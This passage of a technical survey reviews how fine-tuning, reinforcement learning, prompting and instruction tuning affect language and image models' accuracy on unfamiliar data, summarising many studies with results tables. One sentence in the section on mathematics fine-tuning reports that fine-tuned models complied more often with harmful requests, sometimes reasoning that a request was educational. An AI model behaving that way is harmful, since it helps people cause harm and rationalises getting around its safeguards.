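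The study also uses only one in-distribution dataset, SQuAD, which comes from Wikipedia, and most language models are pretrained on Wikipedia. Chance differences between training runs are a smaller worry, since six runs of RoBERTa Large with different random seeds had nearly the same robustness. Prompted models were given at most four SQuAD examples, which adapt a model only weakly.

### Lower robustness without a lower score

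"Fine-tuning reduces robustness" can describe a model whose accuracy on unfamiliar text falls or one whose accuracy rises. Suppose the fine-tuned models in a study follow the line logit(*b*) = logit(*a*) − 1, where *a* is ID accuracy and *b* is OOD accuracy. A pretrained model scores 70% ID and 67% OOD before fine-tuning, which raises its ID accuracy to 85%. The table shows three possible results on the OOD text.

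| | ID | OOD | OOD predicted by the line | Effective robustness | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 70% | 67% | 46.2% | +20.8 | 3 |
| After, if OOD accuracy rises | 85% | 72% | 67.6% | +4.4 | 13 |
| After, if OOD accuracy stands still | 85% | 67% | 67.6% | −0.6 | 18 |
| After, if OOD accuracy falls | 85% | 60% | 67.6% | −7.6 | 25 |

Effective robustness and the absolute drop get worse in all three cases. But people who use the model on the unfamiliar text are worse off only if OOD accuracy falls, which is also the only case where fine-tuning has destroyed a skill the model had.

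The two best models in the study by Awadalla and colleagues resemble the case where OOD accuracy does not change. Researchers have measured the accuracy of image classifiers throughout fine-tuning, and these classifiers provide clear examples of the other two cases.

### Robustness that appears and then vanishes

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of labelled photographs, and tested them after every pass through the data. Pretrained networks gained effective robustness at first, peaked, and then gradually lost it. By the end of training, they had none left on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, two test sets that closely imitate the originals, but they kept some on two less similar test sets. Networks that started from random weights never had a significant amount.

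Accuracy rose both in and out of distribution as the effective robustness disappeared. For example, on the ImageNetV2 trend line, a model that improves from 60% to 80% on ImageNet should improve from about 47% to about 69% on ImageNetV2, a gain of 22 points. A model that starts above the line and gains only 15 points on ImageNetV2 for the same ImageNet improvement is much more accurate than before, but it has lost effective robustness.

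Partway through fine-tuning, robustness peaked higher in larger networks and in those pretrained on more images. On ImageNetV2, the advantage of size had disappeared by the end of fine-tuning. A study that tests only finished models could conclude that size and pretraining add nothing to robustness.

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether the networks lost robustness because they forgot their pretraining. A small network's accuracy on ImageNet, its pretraining task, fell from 69% to 39% during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not help the network retain effective robustness.

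### How a new output layer can distort good features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) propose an explanation for how fine-tuning does harm. In a classifier built on a pretrained network, the pretrained layers turn each input into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, the head, turns the features into a label. The head usually starts with random weights. Full fine-tuning trains the pretrained layers and the head together, while linear probing trains only the head.

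Their theory concerns simple linear networks, and a small example with film reviews shows how it works. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> measure praise in words that critics use and *x*<sub>2</sub> measure praise in words that amateurs use. The network computes

score = *v* · (*b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>)

where *v* is the head and *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> are pretrained weights. Suppose the correct score is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, and pretraining has already found the ideal feature, with *b*<sub>1</sub> = *b*<sub>2</sub> = 1. The head starts at *v* = 0. All the training reviews are by critics, so *x*<sub>2</sub> is always 0.

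Linear probing raises *v* to 1, and the network then scores both kinds of review correctly.

Full fine-tuning changes *v* and *b*<sub>1</sub> together but leaves *b*<sub>2</sub> alone, because *x*<sub>2</sub> is 0 in every training review and *b*<sub>2</sub> therefore has no effect on the training error. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves *v* in proportion to *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>1</sub> in proportion to *v*. With very small steps, *b*<sub>1</sub>² − *v*² therefore keeps its starting value of 1. Training stops when *v* · *b*<sub>1</sub> = 1, at about *v* = 0.79 and *b*<sub>1</sub> = 1.27. The network then scores critics' reviews perfectly, but an amateur review with *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 gets 0.79 instead of 1, because the head was fitted to a feature that grew for critics' words but not for amateurs' words.

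Kumar and colleagues prove that, in linear networks with perfect pretrained features, this error is present throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not remove it. But if the pretrained features are imperfect, full fine-tuning can repair them for the training domain, which linear probing can't do.

Their remedy is to train the head alone, then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the head reaches 1 in the first stage, which brings the training error to zero, so the second stage changes nothing. They tested it on ten distribution shifts, all between sets of images, such as from sketches to photographs or from satellite pictures of North America to ones of Africa and Europe.

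| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which are nearly the same as the training domain. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the OOD data to decide when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

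On one dataset of animal pictures, full fine-tuning shifted the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The theory predicts a larger shift for in-distribution images, but the difference is modest. The two-stage method shifted both by about a twentieth as much, which is stronger support for the claim that it protects the features.

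The advantage of linear probing depends on good features. With features from a weaker pretraining method, full fine-tuning scored higher on both the ID and the OOD test. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports better results for full fine-tuning on images, with average OOD robustness of 73%, compared with 61% for linear probing, the lowest of seven methods. The theory allows for either result, so it is hard to use it to predict which method will do better.

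### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, studied CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions from the web. CLIP can classify a photograph without labelled examples by choosing the best match from a list of captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Researchers can therefore measure its OOD score before fine-tuning and check whether fine-tuning lowers it.

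The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, with two of the five listed separately.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 77.7 |
| Final layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 76.1 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 65.4 |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 79.9 |

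Full fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on the shifted sets by 4.8 points on average, so the model did lose some ability. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on ImageNetV2, the set that most closely imitates ImageNet, but fell by 12.3 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that another network had misclassified.

The last row shows the remedy. If θ<sub>0</sub> stands for the original weights and θ<sub>1</sub> for the fine-tuned ones, the new model uses

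θ = (1 − α) θ<sub>0</sub> + α θ<sub>1</sub>

with α = 0.5 in the table. The averaged model was better than both of its parents on ImageNet and on the shifted sets, and costs no more to run than either of them.

Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights works because fine-tuning started from θ<sub>0</sub>, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually produces a useless one. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models make different mistakes. The zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet. When they disagree, the combined model tends to follow whichever is better on that kind of image. They showed this for models with only the final layer fine-tuned, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging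 the outputs.

Their tests show that training settings can affect any comparison of fine-tuned models. Changing the learning rate tenfold changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy on the shifted sets by as much as 8 points. Most developers pick settings by in-distribution (ID) score, so they can't see this difference.

### Do these explanations hold for text?

Wortsman and colleagues expected their method to work for language but tested it only on image classification, and the two-stage results of Kumar and colleagues also come from images. The question-answering results of Awadalla and colleagues give indirect evidence for language. They found models fine-tuned with prompts more robust, as the distortion theory would predict, because prompt-based fine-tuning adds no randomly initialized output layer.

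The results for adapters and LoRA are harder to explain, because these methods leave the original weights unchanged but were no more robust than full fine-tuning. One possible reason is that the added weights still change the features that reach the output layer, so freezing the original weights protects the pretrained features much less than freezing the features themselves would. Applying the two-stage method and weight averaging to the same 16 datasets would test this directly, but Awadalla and colleagues did not try either method.

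### Large language models fine-tuned on mathematics

More recent studies fine-tune a large language model on one subject and test it on others. This is a bigger shift than changing the source of the passages, because the task often changes too. When it does, the ID and OOD scores come from different kinds of test, so it is more useful to compare a model's OOD scores before and after fine-tuning.

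Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training on supplied answers, to models that had only been pretrained. Their main training set has about 20,000 mathematics problems, each with a long worked solution that a stronger model wrote and a program checked. They compared it with NuminaMath, a set of mathematics problems with lower-quality solutions. They tested the models on mathematics (MATH500), programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and following instructions (IFEval).

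| Model | Fine-tuning data | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Checked long solutions | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | NuminaMath | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 76.8 | 29.1 | 39.7 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Checked long solutions | 90.1 | 31.0 | 48.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | NuminaMath | 72.5 | 7.9 | 37.2 | 37.8 |

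Training on mathematics alone raised every score in the table when the solutions were good, including a 19.2-point gain in science for the larger model. Training on NuminaMath sharply lowered programming scores. It also lowered mathematics scores, so the damage was general rather than a trade of out-of-distribution accuracy for in-distribution accuracy.

The larger Qwen3 model gained 17.6 points in programming from training on the checked solutions, and the smaller one gained 1.9. Across model families, though, parameter count predicts gains poorly. InternLM2.5, which has 20 billion parameters but much lower starting scores, gained 8.4 points in programming and lost 4.2 in following instructions. Ren and colleagues conclude that stronger models learn habits such as checking their work, while weaker ones mostly learn to write at length. One result that supports this is that fine-tuning the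 14-billion-parameter model on long solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised its science score from 44.1 to 53.0, although the solutions contained no science.

The amount of training mattered too. After one pass through the data, the 14-billion-parameter model was much better at mathematics but showed small gains or losses elsewhere, as earlier studies had reported. By eight passes, several OOD scores had dipped, recovered and risen above their starting point. This is nearly the reverse of the image results, where effective robustness peaked partway through training and then faded. Training for 16 passes at a high constant learning rate did eventually lower scores on most tests.

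With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 94.9% on MATH500, and one pass over 20,000 gave 92.9%. The gap was much larger in science, where the scores were 59.9% and 46.8%, so testing only mathematics would have missed much of it.

After training on long solutions, models also complied more often with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that a request was for educational purposes.

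### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that handles text and images.

One of their tasks is a card game in which the model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test, where the prompt states the new rule. The other task is navigating city streets. The model learns to give compass directions, such as "north", and must give relative ones, such as "left", in the OOD test.

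Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some supervised fine-tuning, and used equal amounts of computation. The table shows OOD scores, which are the percentage of games solved for cards and the percentage of correct steps for navigation.

| Task | Starting model | After more supervised fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
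| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered all four OOD scores, so it reduced accuracy on unfamiliar rules as well as raising it on the familiar one. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is so large that the model probably kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. Failing to follow a changed instruction is weak evidence of how the model would handle the same task in a new genre. The gains from RL in the card game are small, and the model still failed most games.

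RL also depended on supervised fine-tuning. Without it, the base model's answers were too long and disorganised for the program to score, and RL failed to improve the model. When supervised fine-tuning went on too long, RL couldn't undo the damage.

Later studies dispute how much of the difference comes from the training method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning can match or beat RL on unfamiliar problems with suitable training data. Ren and colleagues point out that Chu and colleagues used no long worked solutions, which produced broad gains in the Ren group's experiments. For models that handle images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats data as the main issue and tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised examples.

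One proposed explanation for why RL may generalize better than supervised fine-tuning is that RL trains a model on text it wrote itself. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) applies part of this idea to supervised fine-tuning by treating each token as a small RL problem, and reports better results than standard fine-tuning on mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Another proposed explanation is that supervised fine-tuning encourages models to copy patterns from their training data. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) tested models on new combinations of familiar parts and found that RL made them less likely to repeat combinations common in training.

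The pattern also appears outside games. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that RL consistently beat supervised fine-tuning in legal translation, and it cites a study of medical multiple-choice questions in which RL was 8 points more accurate on OOD data. But a higher OOD score doesn't establish greater robustness if the RL model is also better on familiar data. In the card game with images, supervised fine-tuning never matched RL even on the rule it had trained on, although Chu and colleagues tried ten more combinations of settings. Comparing the two methods at equal ID accuracy, as Liu and colleagues did for models of different sizes, would show whether RL preserves more of the robustness gained in pretraining or just improves accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

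## Large models used through prompts

Prompting does not change a model's weights, so unlike fine-tuning, it cannot degrade what the model learned in pretraining. But the solved examples in a few-shot prompt can introduce a shift if they come from a different domain than the text to be classified, such as restaurant reviews placed before a laptop review.

For prompted models, the target drop compares the same weights under two prompts rather than two trained models. One prompt has examples from the target domain and the other has examples from another domain. A target drop near zero means only that the source of the examples made little difference. A model that ignored its examples would have a target drop of zero even if it did badly on the target text.

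### Smaller drops on seven tasks

Calderon and colleagues compared 12 fine-tuned models with 9 prompted ones over more than 14,000 domain shifts. The fine-tuned models had at most 737 million parameters. The prompted ones ranged from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4, and each received an instruction and four solved examples. Four of the seven tasks appeared in earlier sections. The other three are writing a question about a passage, summarising a Reddit post and giving an Amazon review a title.

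The table gives the average drop for each group of models, then the scores of the best fine-tuned model and of GPT-4 on the same test items. The first four tasks use F1, and the three writing tasks use BERTScore, which measures how close the output's meaning is to that of a reference text.

| Task | Average drop, fine-tuned | Average drop, prompted | Best fine-tuned model, ID to OOD | GPT-4, ID to OOD |
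|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.45 | 1.29 | 95.5 to 91.7 | 95.2 to 94.7 |
| NLI | 2.72 | 2.20 | 91.0 to 89.0 | 87.0 to 86.0 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 22.99 | 3.37 | 74.4 to 47.2 | 51.0 to 47.9 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | 0.49 | 83.7 to 83.5 | 71.0 to 71.1 |
| Question writing | 0.17 | 0.13 | 77.7 to 77.5 | 76.0 to 75.8 |
| Summaries | 0.93 | 0.45 | 63.2 to 62.0 | 64.1 to 64.0 |
| Titles | 1.24 | 0.18 | 65.1 to 63.2 | 58.0 to 57.9 |

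The prompted models had the smaller average drop on every task. Sentiment is the most convincing case because the fine-tuned model and GPT-4 had almost the same ID score, so every measure of the gap ranks them the same way. The fine-tuned model's errors rose from 4.5 to 8.3 per hundred, and GPT-4's rose from 4.8 to 5.3. The evidence is still limited, because the comparison used only 200 test items from each of three domains per task to reduce the cost of querying commercial models. With 600 items, a score near 95 is uncertain by almost 2 points either way.

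In summarization, GPT-4 also scored higher than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar text, by 2.0 points. On the four tasks other than sentiment, summarization and aspect-based sentiment, it lost no more than the fine-tuned model did but still scored lower on the unfamiliar text. In question answering, GPT-4's score rose by 0.1 points when the examples came from another domain and the fine-tuned model's fell by 0.2, but GPT-4 still scored 12.4 points lower there.

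The scoring method may explain part of the deficit on titles. BERTScore gives higher scores to output that resembles the dataset's reference texts, and a model fine-tuned on thousands of those texts has learned their style. When Calderon and colleagues read the prompted models' output, they judged it as good as the references or better.

### How a 27-point gap became a 3-point gap

Prompting seems to narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar text most on aspect-based sentiment, the task where fine-tuned models have the largest gap. The best fine-tuned model lost 27.2 points on unfamiliar text and GPT-4 lost 3.1. Of the 24.1-point difference, 23.4 points came from GPT-4's lower score on familiar text and 0.7 from its higher score on unfamiliar text.

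None of the measures that start from the ID score would reveal this:

| | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 27.2 | 3.1 |
| Relative drop | 37% | 6% |
| Error ratio | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Difference in logits | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| OOD score | 47.2 | 47.9 |

GPT-4 would also have high effective robustness. A model that scored 51.0 on familiar text and lost as many logits as the fine-tuned model would score about 24 on unfamiliar text, roughly half GPT-4's score. This robustness is real, but it would gain someone analysing laptop reviews less than one point.

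A likely reason for the pattern is that the fine-tuned model learned its domain's annotation habits, such as exactly which words count as the aspect, from 2,000 labelled examples. Those habits raised its score in that domain but did not help in others. Four examples were too few to teach them to GPT-4, so it had no similar gain to lose in other domains. GPT-3.5 scored 51.9 OOD, 4.7 points more than the fine-tuned model, so prompting may still have a modest advantage on this task.

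The choice between source drop and target drop matters even more for prompted models. GPT-4's worst source drop on this task was 28.9 points, nearly as large as the fine-tuned model's 35.3, but its worst target drop was 6.9, compared with 32.4 for the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 did badly on the hardest domain whichever domain its examples came from. Averaged over the prompted models, differences in difficulty between domains accounted for 99% of the variation in source drop on this task.

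### Tests chosen because a fine-tuned model failed them

The domains in that benchmark differ mainly in topic. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces BOSS, a benchmark meant to have harder shifts. Each of its five tasks has one ID dataset and three OOD datasets from different kinds of sources. For sentiment, the ID set is Amazon reviews and the OOD sets are tweets, film reviews and DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a model.

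They compared models fine-tuned on the full ID data with large models that saw a few ID examples in the prompt. The table shows the results for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 line. The OOD columns show the average of the three scores for each task.

| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | Prompted, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | Prompted, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
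| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Named entities | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned models scored higher on every familiar dataset, but the prompted model, text-davinci-003, scored higher on unfamiliar text in four of the five tasks. Its lead on those four tasks was 8 to 16 points, whereas GPT-4 had no clear lead on unfamiliar text in aspect-based sentiment.

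Yuan and colleagues chose the datasets in a way that inflates this advantage. They fine-tuned a model on the ID data, tested it on all the candidate datasets and gave priority to those where its score fell furthest. Their sentiment model, a T5-Large trained on Amazon reviews, scored 90.9 on Amazon, 92.7 on IMDb and 89.3 on Yelp. They left IMDb and Yelp out of BOSS but included DynaSent, where the model scored 47.4. They therefore selected for datasets that are hard for fine-tuned models, but not for ones that are hard for prompted models. On the film reviews in BOSS, where the fine-tuned model did better, it scored 75.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.1.

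Prompting a less capable model brought less benefit. LLaMA-7B, with ID examples in its prompt, beat the fine-tuned models on 3 of the 15 OOD datasets, compared with 7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 for text-davinci-003.

For ten of the OOD datasets, Yuan and colleagues also tried prompts with examples from the dataset's own training data, so a target drop can be calculated. text-davinci-003 averaged 61.4 with examples from the ID dataset and 60.4 with examples from the OOD dataset, a target drop of −1.0. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 58.6 and 59.7, a target drop of 1.1. The source of the examples made little difference, even though these shifts were selected for their severity. The low scores must have other causes, such as harder text or labelling rules that neither set of examples conveyed.

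### Prompted models of different sizes

GPT-4 and LLaMA-7B differ in much more than size, so testing the effect of size requires a family of models with similar training. Calderon and colleagues tested two such families, Orca 2 and Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter Orca had a smaller average drop than the 7-billion-parameter one on three tasks and a larger drop on the other four, but its OOD score was higher on all seven, by 4 to 39 points. In the Llama 2 family, drops tended to shrink with size, but the 70-billion-parameter model did much worse than the smaller ones on question answering and title generation, perhaps because the researchers had to compress its weights to fit their hardware.

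*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) found a much clearer effect of size among four InstructGPT models from OpenAI. Each prompt contained 32 film-review sentences from one dataset, and the model then classified sentences from the same dataset or from another. OpenAI did not publish the models' sizes, but Ada is presumably the smallest and Davinci the largest.

| Examples from | Tested on | Ada | Babbage | Curie | Davinci |
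|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

Babbage and Davinci were almost equally accurate on familiar text, but on unfamiliar text Babbage lost about 30 points and Davinci at most 1. Each score comes from only 100 test sentences, but the difference is too large to be noise.

It is less clear what the small models failed at. The two datasets share a source, and Gupta and colleagues found that even the smallest fine-tuned GPT-2 lost almost no accuracy between them. The InstructGPT experiment also replaced the labels "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", so a model could work out their meaning only from the examples. The small models could do this when the test sentences came from the same dataset as the examples, but mostly could not when they came from the other,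 near-identical one. The experiment did not include the same comparison with ordinary labels, where the difference between model sizes might have been much smaller.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that larger models generally make more use of the examples in the prompt. It reversed every label, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative". The accuracy of text-davinci-002, averaged over several tasks, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% because the model followed the reversed labels. Small models hardly changed their answers, because they relied on the meanings of "positive" and "negative" they had learned in pretraining. This reliance protects a model from misleading examples. A small model can therefore have a small target drop because it learns little from the prompt, while a large model learns more from both good and bad examples.

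Size also helped in a test of a different kind of shift, compositional generalisation, in which all the parts are familiar but their combination is new. For example, someone who understands "green plate", "black plate" and "green vase" should understand "black vase" too. In *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022) studied this shift in semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a formal query or command. In GeoQuery, one of their three datasets, the model translates questions into the database language SQL, and none of the SQL patterns in the test half occur in the training half.

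They took the prompt examples from either half and the test items from either half, which gives two in-distribution (ID) settings and two out-of-distribution (OOD) settings. They then measured the relative drop from the ID average to the OOD average. This design cancels any difference in difficulty between the halves.

On GeoQuery, the relative drop was smaller for larger models in all four families tested (OPT, BLOOM, CodeGen and Codex). Families trained on computer code had higher OOD scores and smaller relative drops than the others. SQL resembles a programming language, so pretraining data mattered as well as model size. The other two datasets were too hard for much comparison, with every model except the two versions of Codex scoring below 1%. On SCAN, which turns commands such as "walk thrice" into sequences of actions, the larger Codex averaged about 16% OOD and the smaller one 2%,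 but their relative drops were similar. The relative drop alone would therefore hide an eightfold difference in accuracy on new combinations.

Hosseini and colleagues also chose examples for each prompt that included the words of the test question and the symbols of its correct answer. This isolates the skill of combining parts, but it requires knowing the answer in advance, so the scores are higher than a user could expect.

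*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gives some theoretical support for an effect of size. It analyses transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, and finds that those with more capacity can tolerate more shift. This shift is between the regression problems seen in pretraining and those seen in testing. The examples in each prompt always come from the same problem as the test item, so the result does not cover prompts that put restaurant examples before a laptop review.

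### When the examples do harm

Examples in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy when they differ from the text it has to classify. In *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar (2025) tested six families of open models with three kinds of mismatch between the examples and the test items: a different domain, a different dialect, and test items built to be adversarial. The models were significantly less accurate than with matching examples, and their accuracy fell further as the number of mismatched examples grew.

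The earlier studies suggest the opposite. Yuan and colleagues found that examples from the ID dataset raised text-davinci-003's score above its zero-shot score on 14 of the 15 OOD datasets, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 10. Calderon and colleagues found that more examples generally raised both ID and OOD scores, but the drop from ID to OOD stayed the same or grew slightly. A single example was often worse than none, especially for GPT-3.5, possibly because it tended to repeat that example's label.

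Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies tested different tasks. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, more examples helped except on sentiment, and Hatanpää and colleagues tested only classification. A capable model can already recognize a positive review, so examples from the wrong domain add little and can mislead it. In named-entity recognition (finding and labelling names in a text), examples also show which categories to use and how to format the answer, and both carry over to new text. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results fit this explanation. Amazon examples lowered its score on the sentiment of tweets from 68.3 to 65.3, while Wikipedia examples raised its score for finding names in news stories from 51.4 to 57.0.

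Hatanpää and colleagues recommend dropping the examples and describing the target text in words. Their zero-shot prompts with such descriptions did as well as prompts with examples that matched the target text. A user who can write "these are tweets in Scottish English" may therefore not need any labelled tweets. Hupkes and colleagues similarly suggest writing "mascara review" in front of the review.

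Other remedies keep the examples in the prompt. Calderon and colleagues chose the source examples most similar to each test item, but scores did not improve. Sometimes all the chosen examples had the same label, which the model then repeated. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) extends an existing method that adds an explanation of the correct label to the examples. The extension explores explanations for every possible label.

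### What newer models get wrong

The comparisons by Calderon, Yuan and Hosseini and their colleagues, and the InstructGPT experiment, all used models released by 2023. Current models are far more capable, and most recent tests change a question slightly and check whether the model still answers correctly. This is a narrower test than a change of domain, and closer to the contrast sets that Gupta and colleagues used, but it does measure how far a correct answer on one text carries over to another.

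*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four, each with a seed question and three variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, says the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest.

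As with contrast sets, part of that fall is arithmetic, since random mistakes alone would turn a single-try score of 97% into about an 89% chance of getting all four answers right. The same figure would result if a quarter of the prompts in some families were consistently hard for the model, so the consistency score cannot distinguish occasional mistakes from real sensitivity to wording. The exam is also a challenge set. Kelly and colleagues chose seed questions that would be surprising for a leading model to fail, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the models are more reliable on text alone than the headline figure suggests.

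A mistake is stronger evidence of a weakness if the model repeats it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models problems from a graduate economics exam, with and without an added red herring. When the prompt did not ask for an explanation, accuracy was 55.2% on the original problems and 43.6% with the red herring, so errors were 1.26 times as frequent. The study gave the models each problem in five rounds and scored how often their answers stayed the same. This stability score, where 1 means that the answer never changed, was 0.860 on the original problems and 0.867 with the red herring. The red herring moved the models to a different answer, which they gave about as consistently as their original one.

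These averages cover models that answered from 27% to 83% of the original problems correctly, so they do not show whether the strongest models lost less accuracy because of the red herring.

People can also lose accuracy when a question changes slightly. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 46 open-weight models and human volunteers on everyday cause-and-effect problems, then changed one word in each problem so that the correct answer changed too. Both groups became more accurate on some problems and less accurate on others, and the models tended to fail on the same items as each other and as the people. Some of the models' losses on edited questions therefore occur because the edited questions are harder. Comparing model and human scores on the same items can help measure this effect, as it did for the SQuAD test sets built by Miller and colleagues.

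## Instruction tuning and tasks the model was not trained on

GPT-4 and many of the other prompted models above were instruction-tuned. This training is meant to help a model carry out requests unlike any in its training data. But it changes the model's weights, so it could also weaken abilities gained in pretraining, as fine-tuning on a single task can.

A request to an instruction-tuned model can be unfamiliar in three ways. The task may be missing from the instruction-tuning data, such as translation for a model tuned only on classification. The task may be familiar but the instruction may be worded in a new way. Or the task and the wording may both be familiar while the text comes from a new domain, as when a model tuned on film reviews receives a review of mascara. Most of the tests of prompted models described above changed only the domain.

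### Holding out a whole type of task

A model tuned on MNLI has already learned most of what SNLI requires, because both are NLI datasets, so testing it on SNLI doesn't test it on a new task. To avoid this overlap, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, including NLI, translation and sentiment analysis. To test a model on NLI, they tuned it on other clusters and left out every NLI dataset. They also left out the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so close to NLI. They tuned a separate model on a different mixture of datasets for each cluster they tested, and they call these models FLAN.

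FLAN's training used ten instructions for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review that expresses a given opinion. Every version of FLAN started from the same pretrained model, which had 137 billion parameters.

When neither model was given solved examples, FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 datasets, FLAN also won when only GPT-3 was given solved examples. These counts use the instruction that worked best on each dataset's development data, and an ordinary user would not know which instruction that is.

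GPT-3 also had different pretraining, so the comparison with the untuned 137-billion-parameter model is better evidence of what tuning does. Tuning helped on most datasets where an instruction states the task naturally, such as NLI, question answering and translation. It helped on only three of the seven datasets where the task was to finish an incomplete sentence or paragraph. Pretraining consists of continuing text, so the model could already do this without an instruction.

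Tuning on many tasks without instructions was not enough to produce the gain. When Wei and colleagues tuned models on bare inputs and outputs, or on inputs labelled only with the dataset's name, the models did much worse on held-out task clusters than FLAN did. The average score on three held-out clusters also kept rising as the number of clusters in the tuning data grew from one to seven, although sentiment analysis added little.

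These experiments measure how much tuning raises accuracy on unseen tasks, but not how much accuracy a model loses when a task is left out of its tuning data. Measuring that loss requires a second model whose tuning data includes the task's cluster.

### Small models that got worse

Wei and colleagues also tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, and tested them on the same three held-out clusters. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models on the new tasks but made the three smallest worse.

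Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks may use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn the general skill of following instructions. They did not test this explanation. One test would be to tune the 8-billion-parameter model on fewer tasks and see whether the harm shrinks.

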